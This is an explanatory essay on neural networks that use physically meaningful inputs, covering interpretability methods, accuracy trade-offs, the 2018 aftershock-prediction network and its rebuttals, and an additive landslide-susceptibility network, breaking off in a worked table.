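# Neural networks built on physically meaningful inputs: what can be traced, and what it costs in accuracy

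## What physical inputs are and why they might make a network traceable

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the function turns known inputs into outputs close to the known answers. In geoscience and physics, the answers might be which hillsides slid in a storm, or which kind of particle produced a collision. Such networks often predict well, but a prediction is hard to trace back to its reasons because it depends on thousands or millions of weights, and a single weight has no meaning on its own. Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, rate methods on a five-point scale for how easily people can understand them. Linear regression gets five, a decision tree four and an ordinary neural network one.

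Some scientists respond by giving the network only physical inputs, which are named quantities with a known physical interpretation, such as wind stress or relative humidity. The alternative is to use raw inputs, which are data close to what the instrument or simulation produces, such as pixels, waveforms or lists of particles.

An aerial survey of a mountainside produces a grid of heights, and a network could take a 64 by 64 patch of it as 4,096 raw inputs. Alternatively, a geologist could compute the slope angle at the centre of the patch, arctan √((∂z/∂x)² + (∂z/∂y)²), where z is height, and give the network only that number. Slope's role in landslides is well understood. On a steeper hillside, a larger share of the soil's weight pulls it downhill.

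In particle physics the standard example is a jet, a narrow spray of particles that a quark, a gluon or a decaying heavy particle leaves in a detector. The raw input lists the energy E and momentum **p** of every particle in the spray. The jet's mass is one number computed from that list, √((ΣE)² − |Σ**p**|²) in units where the speed of light is 1. If the whole jet came from a single W boson, the jet's mass should be close to the W boson's mass, about 80 GeV.

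A network with two hundred inputs is hard to follow even if every input is physically meaningful. Feature selection, the choice of a small subset of candidate inputs, is therefore a separate step that matters for anyone who hopes to follow the result. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), which argues for models that people can read, cites the finding from psychology that people can handle seven things at once, give or take two.

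### Three ways to trace a prediction

Tracing means following an output back to the inputs that produced it. The most direct way is to read the model, which works if the model has a simple enough form. In an additive model the output is a sum of separate functions, for instance

score = b + f₁(slope) + f₂(rainfall) + f₃(distance to river).

Each f is a curve that one can plot. For one hillside, the whole calculation might be to add −2.0 for the constant b, +1.5 for slope, +0.8 for rainfall and −0.1 for the river, then use a logistic function to turn the total of 0.2 into a 55 per cent probability of a slide. An additive network learns the curves with neural networks and still adds them up. One can also read an equation, and symbolic regression searches for one that fits the data. In the genetic version that Wetzel and colleagues describe, a program mutates and recombines candidate formulas,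 discards the worst and, after many generations, returns one or several that trade simplicity against accuracy.

Attribution leaves the network unchanged and gives each input a number for how much it contributed to one prediction. Layerwise relevance propagation (LRP) does this by passing the output backwards through the layers, and SHAP by averaging an input's effect over combinations of the other inputs. Both also work on raw inputs, but the result is then a map of bright and dark pixels. Rudin shows a photograph of a husky for which the map of evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". Such a map shows where the network gets its evidence but not how it uses that evidence. When the input is a physical quantity such as slope, a geologist can at least disagree with an attribution of +1.5.

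Such an explanation is still a second calculation about the network. Rudin objects that an explanation which matched the network everywhere would be the network, so any usable explanation must be wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user cannot tell which. In their conference talk *Beyond Explainability*, Cybinski and Dawid warn that in physics, the disorder inherent in the data can act like adversarial noise and mislead explanation methods. Their data do not come as a table of named columns, so their warning applies most directly to raw inputs.

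The last way is to remove an input, retrain the network without it and see how much the error grows. Wetzel and colleagues call this feature omission and regard it as a weaker form of interpretation. In one of their examples, a network uses the properties of star clusters to infer the masses of the small galaxies that merged into the Milky Way, and its developers left out groups of inputs to find which ones the task needed. Retraining shows whether another model could do without the input. An older method, permutation importance, shuffles an input's values and measures how much worse the existing model performs, which shows only how much that model depends on the input.

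### What an auditor can check

When a network's inputs are named, an auditor can start by asking whether each one should affect the answer. This is rarely possible with pixels, and networks trained on images have relied on features that should not matter. Rudin describes a chest X-ray network that used the word "portable" in the image, which indicates the type of machine rather than the state of the patient's lungs. Wetzel and colleagues report a similar case in astronomy, with networks that detect gravitational lenses, galaxies whose gravity bends the light of something behind them. The networks were highly sensitive to colour and to the simulated telescope blur in the training images, but insensitive to the Einstein radius, which measures how strongly the lens bends light. A network with physical inputs can use colour only if someone has included it as an input.

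The auditor can also check the sign and shape of the effect. The probability of a landslide should rise with slope over most of its range, and it may fall again on cliffs, where little soil remains to slide. A curve that dropped between 10 and 30 degrees would point to a fault in the data or to another variable that is correlated with slope. Finally, the auditor can test whether the model fails without the input. If slope is the main driver in theory but the network does just as well without it, the network can predict landslides from other inputs, and the explanation based on slope needs revising.

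These checks test whether a network agrees with accepted physics. A network can pass them and still be wrong about a new site, or fail them because the accepted physics is wrong.

### What accuracy a physical input can cost

Call the raw data X, the target Y and the physical inputs g(X), since one computes them from X. The mutual information I(Y; X) measures, in bits, how much knowledge of X reduces uncertainty about Y. For any function g,

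I(Y; g(X)) ≤ I(Y; X).

By the data processing inequality, computing something from data cannot add information about the target. For example, let X be 0, 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and let Y be 1 when X is 2 or 3 and 0 otherwise. X determines Y, so I(Y; X) is one bit. If g(X) is half of X, rounded down, it equals Y and keeps the whole bit. If g(X) is 1 for odd X and 0 for even X, then Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever g(X) is, so g(X) carries no information about Y. A physical input can therefore lose all of the information X has about Y or none of it, depending on whether it keeps the part of X that Y depends on.

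Any rule that runs on the physical inputs g(X) can also run on the raw inputs X by computing g first. Moving from raw to physical inputs can therefore lower the best attainable accuracy or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it.

This holds only if the physical inputs come from X alone. If a geologist adds a map of rock types to the slopes, the inputs include information that the grid of heights lacks, and the inequality no longer ranks the two sets of inputs. Many comparisons in practice include added information of this kind.

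More importantly, nobody has the best possible rule. An actual network's error is the lowest error attainable from its inputs plus a shortfall caused by limited data, a limited network and imperfect training. Physical inputs cannot lower the attainable minimum and may raise it, but they often reduce the shortfall. For example, a network trained on a few hundred landslides has little chance of learning to compute slope from 4,096 heights. Physical inputs should therefore do relatively well on small datasets, and raw inputs should catch up as the data grow, though the dataset size at which raw inputs overtake physical ones has to be found by experiment. That size can also change under distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data encountered in use.

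Wetzel and colleagues describe work in glass physics on predicting which particles in a supercooled liquid will move. Graph neural networks can learn this from the particles' positions. Another group computed about a thousand structural descriptors, averaged them over shells of neighbouring particles, and fitted a linear regression. The regression was highly competitive, and because it was linear, the group could cut the number of descriptors drastically. The descriptors, g(X), therefore kept nearly all the useful information, but the group found a good g partly by borrowing the idea of averaging over neighbours from the raw-input graph networks.

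### AUC, worked on six hillsides

Many comparisons of classifiers use the AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Suppose two networks score six hillsides, three of which later slid.

| Hillside | Slid? | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 2 | yes | 0.70 | 0.20 |
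| 3 | no | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 4 | yes | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 5 | no | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| 6 | no | 0.20 | 0.01 |

Three positives and three negatives make nine pairs. Under network A, hillsides 1 and 2 each outscore all three negatives, which gives six correct pairs. Hillside 4 outscores 5 and 6 but loses to 3, which gives two more. The AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. (A tie would count as half.)

Network B's scores are very different from network A's but fall in the same order, so it ranks the same eight pairs correctly and its AUC is also 0.89. Yet with an alarm threshold of 0.5, network A gives two correct warnings and one false alarm and misses one slide, while network B never gives a warning. AUC depends only on the order of the scores. It does not show whether a score of 0.3 means a 30 per cent chance of a slide, and it does not fall when slides are so rare that false alarms far outnumber correct warnings.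 Two networks with equal AUC may still suit different uses and reach their scores for different reasons.

### When two inputs carry the same information

Physical inputs tend to be correlated. Steep ground, for example, usually has high local relief, the height difference between the highest and lowest points nearby. Suppose that slope and relief are rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, that their correlation is 0.99, and that the erosion rate is slope + relief + noise, where the noise is independent of both and also has variance 1. In a linear model, the simplest kind of network, the credit of an input centred on zero is its coefficient times its value. Here are three linear models and what each does at a site with slope 1.5 and relief 1.4.

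| Model | Variance explained | Credit to slope | Credit to relief | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.99 × slope | 79.5% | 2.99 | 0 | 2.99 |
| 1.99 × relief | 79.5% | 0 | 2.79 | 2.79 |
| slope + relief | 79.9% | 1.50 | 1.40 | 2.90 |

The slope-only and relief-only models have exactly the same accuracy, and the model with both inputs is better by less than half a percentage point. Yet the models' attributions for the site have almost nothing in common. The attributions correctly describe what each model computes, but they cannot show which quantity drives erosion.

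Removing inputs does no better here. If either slope or relief is removed from the model with both inputs and the model is retrained, the error variance rises only from 1.00 to 1.02. An auditor who removed one input at a time would conclude that neither matters, although removing both raises the error variance to 4.98. The choice between the models matters in places where slope and relief don't follow their usual correlation. At a short steep bank in gentle country, with slope 2 and relief 0, the slope-only model predicts 3.98, the relief-only model predicts 0, and the model with both inputs predicts 2.

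Rudin notes that correlated features can give very different models with exactly equal performance, and she counts this as an advantage because a domain expert can pick the model that makes most sense. That seems right for prediction, but it is less reassuring when the goal is to trace outputs to causes. An expert who expects slope to matter will pick the slope model, though the data would have given about equal support to a colleague who expected the opposite. Rudin also says that importance in a purely predictive model does not reflect a causal relationship. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) prefers to fit many good models to resampled versions of the data and report the whole distribution of each variable's importance. In the erosion example, that ought to give wide, overlapping ranges for slope and relief, which would correctly reflect the uncertainty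 about which one matters.

### Whether interpretable models lose accuracy

In a 2018 paper, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019, Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off. Her claim is limited to structured data with meaningful features, which people who cite it tend to omit. She argues that when such data is properly prepared, deep networks and random forests usually perform about as well as logistic regression or a short list of rules.

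Her main experience is in predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. Because her team could read the models, it found errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. Correcting them improved the predictions significantly. Her best-known example is from criminal justice, where three rules about age, sex and prior offences predicted re-arrest in a Florida county about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score with more than 130 factors.

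She also argues that this should happen often, because finite data usually permit many models of nearly equal accuracy, called the "Rashomon set", and a large, varied set probably contains a simple model. This was largely a conjecture in 2018, but the 2025 paper gives a mechanism. Noise in the outcomes makes complex models generalise poorly, which pushes the analyst towards simpler classes of function, where a larger fraction of models is about equally good. The mechanism depends on noise, and Rudin grants that the effect may be weaker where the input determines the answer, such as whether a photograph contains a chair, and that very complex networks dominate in those cases.

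The opposing view is older and still common. The statistician Leo Breiman wrote in 2001, in a passage Rudin quotes, that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods." A survey, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), likewise describes explainability as falling as accuracy rises across families of models, and illustrates this with a figure. Rudin had already criticized a similar figure from DARPA, the American defence research agency, because it did not come from data and its axes had no units.

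Fewer papers measure the accuracy lost to interpretability than offer opinions about it. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reports a comparison by Johansson and colleagues on 16 classification tasks from biopharmaceutical research. The best opaque method beat the main transparent one by less than 5 per cent in accuracy and 0.1 in AUC on average. The paper calls the difference modest, but 0.1 is a fifth of the distance between chance (0.5) and a perfect score (1.0), and an improvement of that size would be very valuable in many applications. The same paper describes a study of public-policy problems that found no direct trade-off and found that interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain. According to *Transparent AI* (2025), the gap may be more significant for high-dimensional data and subtle patterns. *Interpretable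 ML Under the Microscope* (2026) finds a trade-off among interpretable models, since adding polynomial terms makes a linear model more accurate but the number of terms grows so quickly that the model becomes unreadable.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating two substitutions as one. The first replaces a complex model with a simple one while the inputs stay the same, and nearly all of Rudin's evidence is about this. The second replaces raw inputs with physical ones, often while keeping a neural network. Rudin gives less reason to expect accuracy to hold up in this case. Her appendix names pixels and sound files as data on which the choice of algorithm does affect performance, and the interpretable networks she hopes to build for images still take pixels as input. A reader can accept all her claims about tables of meaningful features and still expect to lose accuracy when a jet's full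 list of particles is reduced to five numbers. To separate the two effects on accuracy, an experimenter has to compare a simple model with a complex one on the same physical inputs, and then compare that complex model with one that uses the raw inputs.

### Whether adding physics makes a network interpretable

Wetzel and colleagues consider that models in physics must incorporate basic physical principles to be interpretable. In *Beyond Classification and Prediction*, the philosopher Meskhidze argues that interpretability depends on how a model incorporates those principles. She examines two astronomy projects.

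In the first case, a group modelled the shock at the edge of the solar system, where the solar wind abruptly slows. The group added terms to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, to penalise departures from the governing differential equation and from the initial and boundary conditions. The network then needed only a fraction of the usual data. Meskhidze accepts that this improved performance but denies that it made the network any more interpretable. The developers still lacked "functional transparency", an understanding of the high-level rules by which the trained system gets from input to output. They could not tell how training balanced the terms of the loss against one another, so they could not tell how the network used the physics. She thinks this hardly matters here, because anyone who wants an explanation can run an existing conventional simulation.

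The second project predicted the gravitational field close to asteroids, where the usual analytic formula diverges and there is no such fallback. Over three papers, its two developers changed the architecture, rescaled the outputs, revised the loss and built in an approximate gravity model, checking how the network behaved after each change. Meskhidze argues that this did improve interpretability, because each round gave more reason to think that the network relied on the physical relation they intended. Her evidence is her reading of how the developers worked, and she offers no test of whether the finished network relies on that relation.

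Physical inputs are a different way of adding physics, and neither project depends on them, but Meskhidze's question still applies. Naming the inputs doesn't determine what the layers do with them, so a deep network on slope and rainfall has no more functional transparency than a deep network on heights. Named inputs do let attribution and removal work on quantities people understand, and they make an additive model or an equation worth reading. Even these benefits depend on the inputs staying simple. Meskhidze cites the computer scientist Zachary Lipton's point that heavily engineered inputs can make a linear model harder to understand part by part than a deep network. She also discusses the philosopher Florian Boge's worry that a network may exploit real regularities for which people have no concept yet. A scientist who uses only named quantities is less likely to discover such a regularity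 and, if it is strong, gives up the accuracy it would have provided.

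## Aftershock locations predicted from stress changes

Thousands of aftershocks can follow a large earthquake, and some bring down buildings that the first shock only weakened. Seismologists have long had empirical laws for how many aftershocks to expect and how fast they die away. Predicting where they will strike is harder. The usual physical tool is the Coulomb failure stress change,

ΔCFS = Δτ + μΔσ,

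where Δτ is the change in shear stress on a nearby fault in the direction it would slip, Δσ is the change in stress across the fault (positive if it pulls the two sides apart) and μ is a coefficient of friction. If ΔCFS is positive, the first earthquake, or mainshock, has brought the nearby fault closer to slipping. To compute it, one has to assume how the nearby faults are oriented.

*Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes* (DeVries, Viégas and colleagues, 2018) trained a neural network on stress changes to predict where aftershocks would occur. The paper appeared in *Nature* and received worldwide press coverage. Within a year, critics had matched the network's accuracy with a single neuron, and then matched it again without using stress.

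### The inputs and the network

The team used 199 slip models of 118 earthquakes from SRCMOD, a public database. A slip model estimates how far each part of a fault moved in a large earthquake. Around each rupture, they divided the rock into cubes 5 km on a side, out to 100 km horizontally and 50 km down. They used elastic theory to calculate the stress change at the centre of each cube, and a global catalogue to find which cubes had at least one aftershock between one second and one year after the mainshock. The network had to separate the cubes with aftershocks from those without.

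Stress at a point has six independent components, three for pushing or pulling along the axes and three for shear. The inputs were the absolute values of the changes in these components, plus their negatives. The negatives add no information, since a network can multiply by −1 itself.

The network had six hidden layers of 50 neurons each, and 13,451 parameters in total. The first layer had 12 × 50 weights and 50 constants, or 650 parameters. Each of the next five had 50 × 50 + 50, or 2,550, and the output neuron had 51.

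DeVries and colleagues trained their network on about 75 per cent of the earthquakes, chosen at random, and tested it on the rest. Splitting by earthquake is much stricter than splitting by cube, because neighbouring cubes around one rupture are nearly identical. On the test earthquakes the network's AUC was 0.849, against 0.583 for the classic Coulomb criterion, even though the Coulomb criterion was scored with the best of four sign conventions for each slip model. The network scored 0.956 on the 1995 Kobe earthquake, against 0.544 for the Coulomb criterion, and 0.765 against 0.573 on the 1999 Chi-Chi earthquake in Taiwan.

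Only about 1.8 per cent of the training cubes contained an aftershock, so even a network with a high AUC produces many false alarms. Aftershocks occurred in 6 per cent of the test cubes that the network scored above 0.5, compared with 3 per cent of those that the Coulomb criterion picked out.

The team also checked whether its choice of data had inflated the network's performance. Many cubes are easy to classify because they lie far below the fault, where aftershocks rarely occur. Leaving out everything more than 5 km below the deepest slip removed about 20 per cent of the training cubes but only 3 per cent of the aftershocks, and the network's AUC fell to 0.833. Some earthquakes also had several slip models and so were counted several times. When the team kept one randomly chosen model per earthquake and retrained 20 networks, the lowest AUC was 0.78. All of the networks still beat the Coulomb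 criterion by a wide margin.

### Tracing the forecast to three stress quantities

The network has 13,451 weights, too many to interpret by reading them, so DeVries and colleagues compared a map of its forecast with maps of 40 candidate quantities. They ran the network on a hypothetical earthquake with 1 m of uniform slip on a fault 60 km long, and averaged the forecast along the fault. They then mapped each candidate quantity in the same way, rescaling it and passing it through an S-shaped curve so that it lay between 0 and 1.

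Three quantities each explained more than 98 per cent of the variance in the network's map for idealised earthquakes: the maximum change in shear stress, the von Mises yield criterion (which engineers use to judge when a metal will deform permanently) and the sum of the absolute values of the six stress components. The first two are standard, and the third was new as far as the team knew. The match also held for real earthquakes, where the first two quantities on their own had an AUC of about 0.847. With the deepest cubes left out, both did slightly better than the network, at 0.838.

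The team took this as physical insight and suggested that the three quantities may control how earthquakes are triggered. Coulomb theory predicts "stress shadows", areas right beside the rupture where the earthquake has relieved the stress and aftershocks should be scarce. The network's forecast was instead high within 10 km of the fault in every direction.

The network cannot be computing the von Mises criterion or the maximum shear stress, however similar the maps look, because its inputs omit the signs of the stress changes. Suppose the changes along the three axes are 1, 1 and 0 in one cube and 1, −1 and 0 in another, with no shear in these axes. The absolute values are identical, so the network must give both cubes the same score. But the von Mises criterion is 1 in the first cube and 1.73 in the second, and the maximum shear stress is 0.5 in the first and 1 in the second. The Coulomb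 criterion also depends on signs, so the network could not have learned it either. The network can compute the sum of absolute values, but that sum depends on the choice of axes, which has no effect on the rock. For example, a pure shear of 1 gives a sum of 1, or 2 after the axes turn by 45 degrees.

### One neuron, with stress and without it

Mignan and Broccardo, two researchers in Zurich, published the first full challenge to the network in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network* (2019). They reproduced its AUC of 0.85 and then simplified the model. A single neuron, equivalent to ordinary logistic regression, also reached 0.85 when given only the logarithm of one stress quantity, such as the sum of absolute values. They also noted that DeVries, Meade and others had already obtained about 0.85 with the same stress quantities in 2017, before the network existed.

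They then dropped stress and used the distance r from the cube to the nearest point of the rupture and the mainshock's average slip d, both in metres:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−[10.18 − 2.32 log₁₀ r + 1.16 log₁₀ d])).

This model had an AUC of 0.86. *Nature* published their comment that October as *One neuron versus deep learning in aftershock prediction*. Their review of the wider field, *Neural Network Applications in Earthquake Prediction (1994-2019)* (2019), reported that smaller networks using the original twelve inputs did equally well.

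| Model | Inputs | Fitted parameters | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six hidden layers of 50 | 12 stress values | 13,451 | 0.85 |
| One hidden layer of 30 | 12 stress values | 421 | 0.85 |
| Two hidden layers of 8 | 12 stress values | 185 | 0.85 |
| One neuron | 1 stress quantity | 2 | 0.85 |
| One neuron | distance and slip | 3 | 0.86 |

The often-repeated figure of two parameters is for the one-neuron stress model, while the model with distance and slip has three. Its advantage of 0.01 is too small to mean much on about thirty test earthquakes, but a reader can follow the whole calculation. For a cube 10 km from a mainshock with 1 m of slip, the value inside the brackets is 10.18 − 9.28 = 0.90, which gives P = 0.71. At 50 km, P is 0.33. These are not real probabilities, because training used a balanced sample in which cubes with aftershocks were far more common than in nature. Of the cubes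 scored above 0.5, only 5.4 per cent had an aftershock.

Mignan and Broccardo's review also explains why stress was not needed. The stress change around a fault has positive and negative lobes. Taking absolute values removes the signs, leaving mostly a smooth decline with distance from the rupture, scaled by the size of the slip.

They also prefer distance and slip on principle, because these are measurable, whereas stress is calculated by assuming uniform, elastic rock. This argument is only partly convincing, because their distance and slip values come from the same SRCMOD models as the stress, and seismologists estimate those models from seismograms and ground movement. Distance and slip do require fewer additional assumptions than stress.

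The technology site Synced, in *Harvard & Google Seismic Paper Hit With Rebuttals* (2019), quotes Meade, the 2018 paper's senior author, as replying that approximation by a simpler model "is a core result of our paper". That is a fair reply about the one-neuron stress model, since his team had reported the single-quantity scores themselves, but a weaker one about a model that contains no stress. The 2018 team had included distance to the rupture among their 40 candidates, but it was not among the three best matches. They compared the shape of each candidate's map, after rescaling, with that of the network's map. AUC measures only whether locations are ranked in the right order, so a quantity can match the network's map poorly and still have a high AUC.

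### Shah's objection to the data handling

In *Stand Up for Best Practices*, Rajiv Shah (2019), then a data scientist at the software company DataRobot, separately reported that the network's AUC was much higher on the test data than on the training data. Models normally do somewhat worse on new data, so he suspected leakage, meaning that information about the test answers had got into the training. He also objected that nobody should build a six-layer network when a simpler model is as accurate. His published code, *Issues with Deep Learning of Aftershocks by DeVries*, gets similar results with two passes through 1,500 rows of data, whereas the original used 4.7 million rows.

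*Nature* declined to correct the paper. In January 2019 it told Shah that the team was mainly using machine learning to learn about the natural world and was not concerned with the details of the algorithm. According to Synced, DeVries and Meade wrote to the journal that Shah's concerns had no scientific foundation. They said that, as earthquake scientists, they had wanted insight into aftershock patterns and had gained it.

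That reply does not address leakage, which would matter whatever the goal was. Splitting by mainshock prevents the most obvious leakage, but two large earthquakes close together in space and time can share aftershocks, and a random split may put one in each set. However, a higher test score is weaker evidence of leakage than Shah suggests. AUC varies widely between earthquakes, as Kobe and Chi-Chi show, and a random quarter of 118 earthquakes may happen to be easier to predict.

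Mignan and Broccardo's model has only two or three parameters, too few to memorise aftershock locations, yet it scored as well as the network on the same test set. Memorisation is therefore not needed to explain the score of 0.85. The result also strengthens Shah's point about model selection, because the network's extra 13,000 or so parameters did not improve accuracy.

### Why AUC cannot separate stress from distance

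Take one mainshock, ignore direction, and suppose that the stress change falls with the square of the distance.

| Cube | Distance (km) | Stress change (MPa) | Aftershock? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.6 | yes |
| 2 | 10 | 0.4 | no |
| 3 | 20 | 0.1 | yes |
| 4 | 25 | 0.064 | no |
| 5 | 50 | 0.016 | no |
| 6 | 100 | 0.004 | no |

Two cubes have aftershocks and four do not, which makes eight pairs. Ranked by stress, highest first, cube 1 is above all four empty cubes and cube 3 is above three of them, so the AUC is 7/8. Ranking the cubes by distance, nearest first, gives the same order and therefore the same AUC. This holds however quickly stress falls with distance, as long as it always falls. The two inputs would have the same AUC for any pattern of aftershocks around this earthquake.

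With several earthquakes in the pool, distance alone is no longer equivalent, because more slip means more stress at the same distance. If a second mainshock slipped 4 m where the first slipped 1 m, its stress change at 20 km would be 0.4 MPa, the same as the first one's at 10 km. Including slip as an input repairs this. When stress is proportional to d/r²,

log(stress) = constant + log d − 2 log r,

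and a neuron that takes log d and log r can reproduce any neuron that takes log(stress).

The coefficients that Mignan and Broccardo fitted, 1.16 for slip and −2.32 for distance, are in the ratio 1 to −2. Their equation therefore ranks cubes exactly as a stress proportional to d/r² would, where d is slip and r is distance. Elastic theory gives roughly that decline beside a long fault, at distances greater than the rupture's depth but shorter than its length. One can read the equation as a stress model without the stress calculation, or the original network as a laborious way of measuring distance. Mignan and Broccardo prefer to see a power law in distance, which fits a pattern seismologists had already observed, but their AUC isn't evidence for that reading over the other.

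The critics could make this simplification because they knew the twelve inputs were stress changes. They could ask what the magnitudes of those changes depend on and try that as input instead. But knowing what the inputs meant did not make the first physical explanation the only possible one. The 2018 team had candidate inputs that carried much the same information, as with slope and relief, and found a stress explanation after giving the network only stress.

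### Tests that can tell them apart

A better test compares places at equal distance from the fault but with different stress, or scores something other than the ranking of the cubes. Bach and Hainzl (2012) ran such a test before the dispute began. In *Improving empirical aftershock modeling*, they compared the likelihood that different models gave to the aftershocks of the Landers, Hector Mine and Parkfield earthquakes in California. Fault geometry was the most valuable information. Maps of static stress also improved the forecasts for aftershocks away from the fault, but data on ground shaking added nothing significant.

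Sharma, Hainzl and colleagues (2021), in *Is Coulomb Stress the Best Choice for Aftershock Forecasting?*, tested how well each quantity estimates the number of aftershocks, not just whether a cube contains any. Simple stress quantities beat the classic Coulomb calculation, as in 2018, but they also beat the distance-and-slip model. Stress therefore seems to carry some information that distance and slip lack, so Mignan and Broccardo's claim that the network's stress inputs offered nothing new looks a little too strong.

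The 2018 comparison may also have understated how well Coulomb stress predicts aftershock locations. The team calculated the stress on faults parallel to the mainshock's, which puts the lowest predicted risk right beside the rupture, where aftershocks are most common. Mignan (2019), in *Forecasting aftershocks*, suggests that the result depends on how much of the region's existing stress the mainshock relieves. If it relieves all of that stress, the calculated Coulomb change turns positive around the rupture, and the criterion might then also score about 0.85, though he calls this speculation.

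*Earthquake Aftershock Forecasting using Conditional Generative Models* (2026) describes aftershocks as concentrating along the fault and in the lobes where Coulomb stress has risen, and notes that standard operational models still spread them evenly in all directions. If that is right, direction matters, and both sides of the 2018–19 dispute used inputs that left out most of the information about it. The practical drawback of restoring that information is that the stress calculation needs a detailed model of the rupture.

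### Networks against stronger baselines

The Coulomb criterion was a weak baseline for the network, and weak baselines were common in the field. Mignan and Broccardo found 77 papers from 1994 to 2019 that applied neural networks to earthquake prediction. Virtually all claimed success, but only 47 per cent compared the network with any baseline. The baseline was usually another machine-learning method on the same inputs. Most of the other baselines used random or evenly spread earthquakes, although real earthquakes cluster.

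One of the 77 used raw inputs. Huang and colleagues turned maps of Taiwanese earthquakes into images of 65,536 pixels and trained a network on fewer than 500 of them to predict whether a magnitude 6 earthquake would follow within 30 days. Its score, the hit rate minus the false alarm rate, was 0.303, compared with at most 0.065 on randomised catalogues. Some networks with a handful of inputs had reportedly scored 0.5 or more for similar magnitudes, but on fewer than ten test cases. Neither result shows how raw inputs would affect predictions of aftershock locations, because the task was different.

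Work from 2026 uses tougher comparisons. *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts* (2026) tests a neural network that forecasts weekly earthquake counts on a map grid in Central Asia. The network beat a linear model, but its advantage disappeared once the linear model had a separate constant for each grid cell to account for some places having more earthquakes than others.

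D'Alessandro's *PISAS v1.0*, a preprint from September 2026, uses a neural network to predict how many aftershocks of magnitude 4.5 or more will occur in the first 30 days. The inputs are all physical: the mainshock's magnitude, its depth and three measures of how active the area was beforehand. The network explained 53 per cent of the variance in the logarithm of the count for held-out earthquakes from 2020 to 2025. Compared with a straight-line fit on magnitude alone, it reduced the error by 5.0 per cent, and by 4.3 per cent when whole regions were missing from the training data. The gain is small, but it held under both kinds of distribution shift.

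The same network also predicts how fast aftershocks die away, but it explained almost none of the variance in decay speed in new regions. D'Alessandro built the standard decay law into the output, so that the predicted rate always falls with time and adds up to the predicted count. An otherwise equivalent network without that constraint was no more accurate, and its predictions sometimes broke those rules. He also cites a 2025 paper by Asayesh and colleagues that instead adds information about the mainshock's source to the standard statistical model of aftershock cascades, to improve its first forecasts.

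## Landslides in the eastern Himalaya

A landslide susceptibility map scores each patch of ground for how prone it is to slide, but does not predict when. Planners use such maps to decide where to put roads and houses, and a planner who refuses a building permit will want to know why the site scores high. DeVries and colleagues could only infer what their aftershock network computed by comparing its map with candidate formulas. Youssef, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Landslide susceptibility modeling by interpretable neural network*, avoided this guesswork by building an additive network, which they call a superposable neural network. Its score is a sum of terms that a reader can examine separately. Unusually, it can fit separate curves to products of inputs, such as slope times rainfall.

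### The map and the 15 inputs

The team studied 4,190 square kilometres of the easternmost Himalaya, divided into Dibang, Lohit and the range front. Dibang and the range front overlap by roughly 620 square kilometres, so the three areas are not independent tests. Annual rainfall drops from about 7,000 mm at the front of the range to about 200 mm in the interior. In satellite images from November 2017, landslides show up as bare scars in dense vegetation. The team mapped 2,289 of them on a grid of 30 m cells, and they cover 0.7 per cent of the study area.

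Ten of the 15 inputs describe the terrain: slope, aspect (the compass direction the slope faces), elevation, local relief, drainage area, distance to the nearest channel and four measures of curvature. Three describe water: mean annual rainfall, river discharge and the number of extreme rainfall events a year. The other two are the distance to the nearest boundary between rock units, usually a fault, and the distance to the major faults that bound the range.

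All of these inputs are physical, but their names can mislead. An "extreme rainfall event" is a day with more rain than the 90th percentile for that location, counting only days with measured rain. About a tenth of rainy days are therefore extreme at every location. A place with 13 extreme events a year has about 130 days of measured rain, so the input measures how often it rains rather than how hard.

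### How the network is built

The score of a cell is

S = f₁(χ₁) + f₂(χ₂) + f₃(χ₃) + …,

where each χ is either one input or a named product of inputs. Each function is a constant plus a few bell-shaped bumps,

f(χ) = c + Σₖ wₖ exp(−(aₖχ + bₖ)²),

and training sets the heights, widths and positions of the bumps. Youssef and colleagues report that training all the curves together was extremely hard to get to converge, so they used a longer route with six steps.

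1. They multiply the inputs in pairs. Fifteen inputs give 105 pairs, which makes 120 candidates with the single inputs included.
2. They run a tournament. A program puts the candidates into random groups, trains a small network on each group and removes candidates to find the one that matters most for AUC. The winner gets a point. After several thousand groups, the program adds candidates to the model in order of points.
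3. They train a large "teacher" network on the selected candidates. The teacher can mix its inputs freely, so nobody can read it.
4. They divide the teacher's score among the inputs. A tiny network that takes only the top-ranked input fits what it can of the score, and the program subtracts the result. If the teacher gives a cell 0.80 and the tiny network outputs 0.30, the next input's network has to fit the remaining 0.50. The program goes round the inputs repeatedly until the fit stops improving.
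5. For each input, they add up its tiny networks and fit one curve of the form above to the total.
6. They add the curves together.

The teacher's role is to supply a graded score for each cell, which is an easier target for a constrained model to learn than the landslide map's yes-or-no labels.

The fourth step affects how far anyone can trust the credits. When two inputs contain the same information, the one that goes first can get the credit for what either could have explained, much as relief got no credit in the slope-only model from the erosion example.

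### Reading the score of one cell

Here is a cell with invented credits for four terms. The second column is for a cell that differs only in facing the opposite way.

| Term | Value | Credit, facing 160° | Credit, facing 340° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope × annual rainfall | 0.8 × 4,000 mm = 3,200 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Aspect | 160° or 340° | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Elevation × slope | 1,500 m × 0.8 = 1,200 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
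| Distance to nearest fault | 2 km | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Score | | 0.80 | 0.68 |

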